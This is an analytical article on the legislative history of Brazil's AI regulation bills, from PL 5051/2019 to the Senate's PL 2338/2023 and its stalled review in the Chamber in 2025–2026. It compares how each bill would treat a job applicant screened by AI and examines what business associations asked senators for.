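Under PL 5051/2019, an employer would have broken the law if nobody looked at a woman's job application, but no regulator could have punished it. She could have sought damages from the AI system's "supervisor", but the bill didn't define that term, and it might have meant the employer or a junior recruiter who ran the program.

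**PL 21/2020.** She would probably have had to prove negligence to win compensation, with at most the system's general criteria to go on.

Under PL 872/2021, the software could have rejected her without human involvement, as long as a person was able to intervene. A biased or untraceable decision would have broken the bill's rules, but she could have sought compensation only under existing law.

The Senate text lists recruitment and the screening of candidates as high-risk. The employer would have to tell a candidate that it was using AI, and she could ask for an explanation, challenge the result and request human review. She could also complain to the authorities, which could fine the employer. If she sued, the judge could require the employer to prove it was not at fault.

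The Senate text is the best of the four for her, but it would not guarantee her the job, because a human reviewer might repeat the mistake. The employer could also argue that the high-risk rules do not apply because its software performed only a narrow procedural task and did not influence the outcome. That argument would be reasonable if the program only sorted applications by date, but weak if it ranked candidates.

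### Which ideas survived?

Gomes said that his substitute covered the principles of all three earlier bills. It does include most of the principles they shared, such as transparency, safety, human rights and protection against discrimination, and it also includes their support for research, education and innovation. However, it may not have taken these from the earlier bills.

He specifically credited PL 21/2020 with the idea of dividing regulation among sector agencies. The Senate kept the agencies' role but added the ANPD as coordinator, partly to cover uses that no agency oversees. This would close the gap around recruitment software. The Senate text also includes self-regulation, now alongside a public authority with the power to punish.

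Some of the amendments to PL 872/2021 also influenced the Senate text. Gomes linked its section on workers to proposals by the senators Paulo Paim and Rogério Carvalho. Paim had wanted a study of the effects on employment before companies used AI in consumer services or governments used it in public services. Gomes adopted this concern in a more general form.

Gomes rejected Valentim's rule that AI must always assist a human decision. Valentim had also filed it as an amendment to PL 872/2021, and Gomes wrote that it was the only proposed principle he had not incorporated. He argued that many systems exist to work without supervision. His examples were a digital camera, which adjusts its own settings for people who lack the expertise, and an electrical protection system, which has to act faster than a person can react.

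These examples are convincing against the word "always". They also make it hard to accept that the Senate text covers all of PL 5051/2019, since the rule was that bill's most important provision. The Senate text dropped the human supervisor's liability along with the rule.

Gomes's text also dropped the guideline on adopting AI gradually, although both Senate bills had included it. He listed the two amendments deleting it from PL 872/2021 among those his text reflected.

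The Senate dropped the most distinctive parts of the Chamber text, including its default of fault-based liability and its instruction that authorities regulate AI only when "absolutely necessary". It also reversed the copyright exception, so that commercial developers would generally have to pay for protected works they use in training, and copyright holders could refuse permission. The Senate restored, in a stronger form, some of what Canziani had removed from Bismarck's original bill, including impact assessments and the right to ask about a harmful result.

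### Who gets the last word?

The choice of bill also changed which house could settle a disagreement. Under article 65 of Brazil's constitution, a bill that passes one house goes to the other for review. The second house can approve it unchanged and send it to the president, reject it and have it archived, or amend it and return it to the house where it began.

If the Senate had put its text into PL 21/2020 as a substitute, the bill would have gone back to the Chamber, and deputies could have rejected the Senate's changes and sent their own 2021 text to the president. Because the Senate passed PL 2338/2023 instead, any changes the Chamber makes will go to the Senate, which can accept or reject them but cannot write new ones at that stage. If senators reject them all, the text they approved in December 2024 goes to the president.

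This was a considerable advantage for the Senate, but Gomes did not give it as a reason, and saying that it motivated him or Pacheco would be speculation. The advantage is also limited, since the Chamber can reject the whole bill or not vote on it.

### Back in the Chamber, 2025 and 2026

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by Canziani, who had written the 2021 text that the bill replaced. Aguinaldo Ribeiro (PP, Paraíba), who had steered a major tax reform through the Chamber, became rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a vote. According to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), the committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

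The report took much longer. In the meantime, the federal government sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, according to a column in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) that criticized the Senate text. Under the constitution, only the president can propose bills that create federal executive bodies, so the government may have wanted to protect the new system from a legal challenge.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported him as saying that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also reported that Ribeiro had not finished. Motta's wish for an agreement makes sense because, under article 65, the Senate could otherwise discard the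 Chamber's work.

By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There was no sign of a Chamber vote by early December.

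### Is the Chamber returning to PL 21/2020?

Canziani's interview with Congresso em Foco offers some support for this view. She said the new law could reuse some of the 2021 bill's ideas, and she wanted a debate organised by sector. She worried that small and medium-sized developers could not afford to comply with a complex law, and she questioned whether the law should cover copyright at all.

But when the interviewer asked which ideas she meant, she named digital education, which was not the disputed part of the 2021 bill. She also said that Brazil did not necessarily need new liability rules, because the civil and consumer codes already covered much of this. That position is closer to the Senate text than to PL 21/2020, which had its own fault rule.

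Ribeiro's position is less clear. In June he called for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests rules that can adapt as the technology changes, which could mean a short law of principles or a detailed one that regulators update.

*Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) reported in late November that Ribeiro favoured more flexible obligations for AI. The article strongly criticises Ribeiro and mostly concerns a different bill, on competition in digital markets. Even if it describes his position correctly, he could loosen the Senate text considerably and still keep its fixed risk classes, central regulator and fines, none of which PL 21/2020 had. The two deputies seem to want a lighter law than the Senate approved, but their statements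 do not amount to a plan to revive the 2021 bill.

The Chamber's current term ends on 31 January 2027. Under its rules, the Chamber then archives many unfinished bills but not those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 would remain pending. The special committee would end with the term, and the next Chamber would have to create another one or take the bill to the floor by a different route.

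## Which texts did business groups prefer, and how did they press for them?

Business associations told senators for several years that they wanted light rules on AI, but there is less evidence that they wanted any of the three earlier bills. In one letter in the Senate's files, a caucus of legislators asked for the approval of PL 21/2020. The associations themselves mostly asked for more time, or for changes to whichever text the Senate was considering.

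A request to delay the jurists' draft does not show that a group preferred another bill. A group that wanted delay might also have been happy with the Chamber text, but critics who wanted a stricter law asked for delay too. Letters and testimony are better evidence of what a group wanted than of whether it influenced the result.

### The letters in the Senate's files

The Senate's log of PL 21/2020 lists four relevant letters, with a one-line description of each. In the earliest, dated 25 November 2021, the Parliamentary Front for Entrepreneurship (FPE) supported approval and asked the Senate's leadership to move the bill forward for senators to consider. Three days earlier, Senator Rodrigo Cunha had asked for the science and technology committee to examine the bill as well, which would have added a step.

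The FPE did not get what it wanted. The Senate took another ten weeks to formally receive the bill, then sought a replacement for it. The caucus is the only author listed in the log for the letter, so the letter is good evidence about legislators sympathetic to business but only indirect evidence about business itself.

ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, sent the other three letters, one of them with "MCB". That name is presumably a slip for MBC, Movimento Brasil Competitivo, a business-backed group that campaigns on competitiveness. On 13 February 2023, the two groups asked the Senate not to vote on the report on the AI framework before a broad public consultation. ABES sent a second letter that day with the business sector's position on the jurists' final report, and further comments on the report on 23 March.

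All three letters predate PL 2338/2023, which Pacheco introduced in May 2023. They are in the file of PL 21/2020 because the Senate had attached the jurists' report to the three earlier bills. Their descriptions mention only the jurists' work, so their presence in the file is not evidence that they supported the Chamber text.

The FPE wanted the Senate to move quickly on a light text, while ABES and MBC asked it to take more time when the text before it was heavier. Both requests fit a preference for lighter rules. However, ABES had already called for wide public participation in July 2021, when the Senate was considering Vital do Rêgo's six-article bill, so its 2023 request was not simply a reaction to the jurists.

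### What four associations told the Senate in July 2021

The most detailed evidence of business views is Senado Federal's transcript of the debate on PL 872/2021, held on 16 July 2021. Twelve guests had five minutes each for their opening remarks. Four of them represented business:

- Sergio Paulo Gallindo, of Brasscom, an association of technology companies;
- Loren Spíndola, of ABES;
- Rafael Krug, of Fenainfo, a federation of information technology companies;
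- Igor Luna, of câmara-e.net, which represents the digital economy.

Most of the others came from the federal government and public bodies. The list included no union, consumer group or digital rights organisation.

None of the four asked the Senate to pass PL 872/2021. Krug thought it was much too early to regulate AI at all. Spíndola called the bill a possible start to the debate and suggested that the rapporteur write a substitute with broad participation. Gallindo and Luna praised the initiative and asked for more discussion.

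Gallindo had the most developed theory of what a law should do. He argued that governments regulate in advance where there are monopolies or essential facilities, as in telecommunications, but that countries leading in technology let it develop and deal with harm afterwards. He therefore wanted Brazil's law mainly to promote AI, with money for research and training, and noted that public investment in AI in Brazil was only 1.3 percent of private investment. His outline for the law also included principles, clear definitions, recognition of good corporate practice, an advisory council drawn from several sectors, and limits on the government's use of AI.

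He went too far when he said that there was no precedent for advanced countries regulating technology in this way. He was answering a question from Gomes that began with the European Union's proposed AI rules. Those rules were not yet in force, but the proposal suggested that Europe did not intend to wait.

Luna wanted a law of general guidelines that Congress could revise, with the details left to specialised agencies. For example, the aviation regulator would handle AI in aircraft, and the health regulators would handle AI in medicine. He compared regulating AI in 2021 to regulating the internet in the 1970s, and said that voice assistants would have reached people much later if companies had needed government approval first. The comparison supports a cautious law, but it is weaker as a criticism of the bills then in Congress, since none of them required prior approval.

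Spíndola proposed matching rules to risk and regulating the use of AI, but not its creation or development. She asked for regulatory sandboxes, analysis of a regulation's likely impact, and self-regulation by sector. She also warned against copying the European debate about a new regulatory agency. She said the data protection authority, ANPD, could deal with AI that used personal data, but that much of AI uses other data, such as weather or farming data.

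Business groups' main arguments concerned competitiveness, legal uncertainty and the speed of technological change. Krug cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add 5.4 percent to Latin America's GDP within ten years. That figure suggests how much is at stake, but it does not show how much a law would reduce that gain. None of the four raised the cost of compliance for small firms, which Canziani emphasised in 2025.

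### Did business support any of the three bills?

The transcript suggests that business groups opposed PL 5051/2019. Valentim had tried to add his rule on human supervision to PL 872/2021 through Amendment 17, and Krug asked senators not to approve the amendment. He said the rule would require a city with automated traffic lights to post an officer at every junction, and farmers to accompany their drones. Spíndola made a similar argument about supervision in general, citing a spam filter that waits for someone to confirm each unwanted email and a pacemaker that waits for a doctor.

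Krug's example of traffic officers relies on an extreme reading of the rule, because one control room could supervise all of a city's traffic lights. The pacemaker is a better example because it must act within moments.

PL 872/2021 had no business backers in the debate either. It received general praise for raising the subject, but the associations objected to particular provisions. Spíndola and Krug criticised the guideline that Brazil adopt AI gradually. Luna argued that developers can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it at the source, which is an argument against the bill's requirement that decisions be free from discriminatory bias. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) who studies the social effects of AI, made the same technical point, so the objection did not merely reflect companies' self-interest.

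The common claim is most plausible for PL 21/2020. The Chamber passed its text less than eleven weeks after the debate, with all three tools Spíndola had requested. The text also left oversight to sector agencies, as Luna wanted, and treated bias as something to reduce. An association that held these views in July would have liked much of the September text.

Still, this is an inference from similar ideas. A member of the public asked the speakers whether PL 872/2021 or PL 21/2020 was better, and only Kaufman answered. She thought both were too general, and noted that they ran to four and seven pages while the European proposal had 108. We can infer little from the business speakers' silence, because the chair normally took one answer per question. In any case, the Chamber had not yet adopted Canziani's version.

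The four speakers' statements also match the Chamber text poorly on liability, one of its most disputed parts. None of them asked for a new fault-based rule. Gallindo said that whoever caused damage should repair it and that the civil code already provided for this. Luna likewise pointed to the civil and consumer codes. Their 2021 statements on liability are closer to the Senate text of 2024 than to PL 21/2020.

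### Delay was not only a business demand

Several people who did not represent companies also wanted the Senate to wait. Gomes asked whether it made sense to regulate AI before the new data protection law was working fully. Marcio Migon, who coordinated Brazil's Internet Steering Committee and advised the science minister, replied that the simple answer was no. Senator Izalci Lucas said the Senate should not approve the bill that year, and perhaps not the next.

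Kaufman was uncomfortable with the haste for a different reason. She thought a short, general law would be ineffective, and she criticised PL 872/2021 for having no fines and not specifying who would enforce it. She asked for more time because she wanted a fuller law, so the letter from ABES and MBC is not enough on its own to establish that the two groups wanted PL 21/2020.

The Senate did give them time, as almost 22 months passed between their letter and the vote in December 2024. In his report, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), Gomes counted 83 speakers at the committee's sessions in late 2023 and 16 more at a later debate in the full Senate. He wrote that the Senate had received submissions, analysed them and decided, which he defended as a normal part of representative democracy. He distinguished this process from a public consultation that records and publishes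 contributions online, so if ABES and MBC wanted one, they did not get it from the committee.

Gomes also acknowledged that some people had argued for no regulation, for a moratorium on the debate or for obstructing the bill. He considered these positions legitimate but did not name the people who held them.

### The Pontes substitute

Senator Marcos Pontes (PL, São Paulo) was science minister when the federal government published its AI strategy in April 2021. By 2023 he was vice-chair of the CTIA, and on 28 November that year he filed a complete replacement text, the first amendment the committee received.

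From his first report in June 2024 until the committee's vote in December, Gomes recommended accepting part of the substitute. Some of Pontes's ideas therefore either entered the Senate text or were already in it. The log of PL 21/2020 gives the amendment's number and outcome but not its contents, so it is not evidence that the substitute revived the Chamber text.

Pontes's later actions suggest that he was also trying to change PL 2338/2023 itself. He filed 14 more amendments in June and July 2024, after Gomes presented his own text. The committee accepted one in full and five in part.

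On 18 June 2024 he also asked for more public hearings. His request, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), proposed sessions on classifying risk, governance, self-regulation, enforcement and support for innovation. He mostly wanted to discuss how PL 2338/2023 should work, including its definition of high risk, its algorithmic impact assessments and the powers of its regulator, along with incentives for small companies.

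The request listed 27 guests, including ABES, CNI (the national confederation of industry), Google, câmara-e.net, several start-ups and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It also included some academics and research institutes, but no union or consumer organisation.

### Who spoke at the hearings

The committee approved Pontes's request the same day, and other senators added guests. It then held four hearings. Business groups dominated the first, on 1 July, with ABES, MBC, CNI, the internet companies' association Conselho Digital and the AI industry association Abria. The next day, the telecoms association Conexis and the technology federation Assespro appeared alongside the trade union confederation CUT, Transparência Brasil and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations.

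On 3 July, Google, câmara-e.net and the banking federation Febraban appeared at the same hearing as the musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat and a representative of dubbing artists. The last hearing, on 4 September, was about self-regulation and good practice. CNI returned for it, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington-based trade association, took part. Altman does not appear among the speakers at any of the four hearings. The committee held no separate hearings on enforcement or support for innovation.

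Business groups had also addressed the committee in October 2023, when ABES, Brasscom and Fiesp, the federation of industries of São Paulo, sent speakers. The official lists show that companies had ample access to senators, but not what each witness asked for. The presence of CNI and Google at hearings on PL 2338/2023 therefore does not show that either wanted PL 21/2020.

Despite the July hearings, the committee put off its decision after Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests on 9 July to postpone both the discussion and the vote. The log records no link between his requests and any company or association. Brasil de Fato reported that lobbying had helped to block an earlier vote, but this is only one outlet's account.

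### What business won and lost

Of nearly 200 amendments, the committee accepted 27 in full and 57 others at least in part. The log lists the senators who filed the amendments but not any groups that may have suggested them, so these counts do not measure how successful business groups were.

It is more useful to compare the associations' requests of July 2021 with the two later texts.

| Request, and who made it | Chamber text, 2021 | Senate text, 2024 |
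|---|---|---|
| Match rules to risk (ABES) | Authorities weigh concrete risks | Fixed classes, with extra duties for high risk |
| No supervision of every system (ABES, Fenainfo) | No such rule | No such rule; human review for high-risk systems |
| Leave details to sector agencies (câmara-e.net) | Sector agencies only | Sector agencies, coordinated by ANPD |
| Encourage self-regulation (ABES) | Included | Included, alongside a public authority with power to fine |
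| Rely on existing liability law (Brasscom) | New fault-based default, with exceptions | Existing law, with help in proving a claim |
| Make promotion the law's main purpose (Brasscom) | Prominent, but with no budget | Included, but beside extensive duties |

The Senate granted at least part of most of these requests, usually with an added obligation. ABES, for example, wanted risk-based rules, and the Senate adopted them along with impact assessments and fines. The Senate's reliance on existing liability law also fits what Gallindo and Luna had said, but neither had asked for the rules that help injured people prove a claim.

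The transcript links one business group, Fenainfo, to specific amendments in two cases. Krug, speaking for the group, opposed Amendment 17, and Gomes later rejected the amendment's rule on human supervision. Krug also praised Senator Rose de Freitas for trying to delete the guideline on gradual adoption, and Gomes's text left that guideline out.

Its influence is uncertain even here. Jackline Conca, an official at the Ministry of Economy, had criticised the gradual-adoption guideline earlier in the same debate, and Spíndola referred to her remarks when she made the same point. Gomes's example of an electrical protection system resembles Spíndola's pacemaker example, but he may have thought of an obvious case independently.

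The copyright outcome went against companies that wanted to train AI on protected works without paying. None of the four associations mentioned copyright in July 2021, so the debate does not show whether they valued the Chamber's exception.

### The replies to business

Gallindo's approach depended on trusting companies. He said they valued ethics and were already correcting problems in their models. Fabricio da Mota Alves, a member of the national data protection council, had argued the opposite earlier in the debate. He welcomed general principles as a start but said they were not enough, because companies need incentives to respect legal limits. He wanted records that an inspector could check and a body able to impose penalties, possibly the ANPD.

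The ANPD's president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, agreed on the need for a regulator or supervisor. He argued that a law cannot regulate every aspect of AI in detail, so somebody must be able to fill in the rest later, which also addresses the worry that rules age quickly. Luna's sector agencies could do some of this too, so the disagreement was largely about whether they needed a coordinator.

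Business had support from other public institutions. Gomes reported that the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the government, had warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. The TCU favoured rules flexible enough to change with the technology. That position is compatible with a strong regulator and does not require a law made only of principles.

Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society group, made a similar point about enforcement when it criticized Bismarck's bill. Its founder, Bruno Bioni, also spoke to the CTIA in October 2023.

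Krug told senators that AI would not cause unemployment. He cited the United Kingdom, where he said jobs had moved between occupations, and concluded that the law did not need to require human involvement to protect employment. But a worker can lose a job even if total employment stays the same, which is the risk that prompted the employment studies Paim proposed. CUT spoke at the July 2024 hearings, but Gomes credited the Senate text's section on workers to senators, not the unions.

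### The same arguments in the Chamber

In 2025 Canziani made some of the associations' arguments. Her view of liability was almost the same as the one Gallindo and Luna gave the Senate in 2021, and her call for a debate organised by sector was close to Luna's position.

Business groups have less reason to press for a return to PL 21/2020 now that they can seek lighter obligations, or more power for sector agencies, through amendments to PL 2338/2023.
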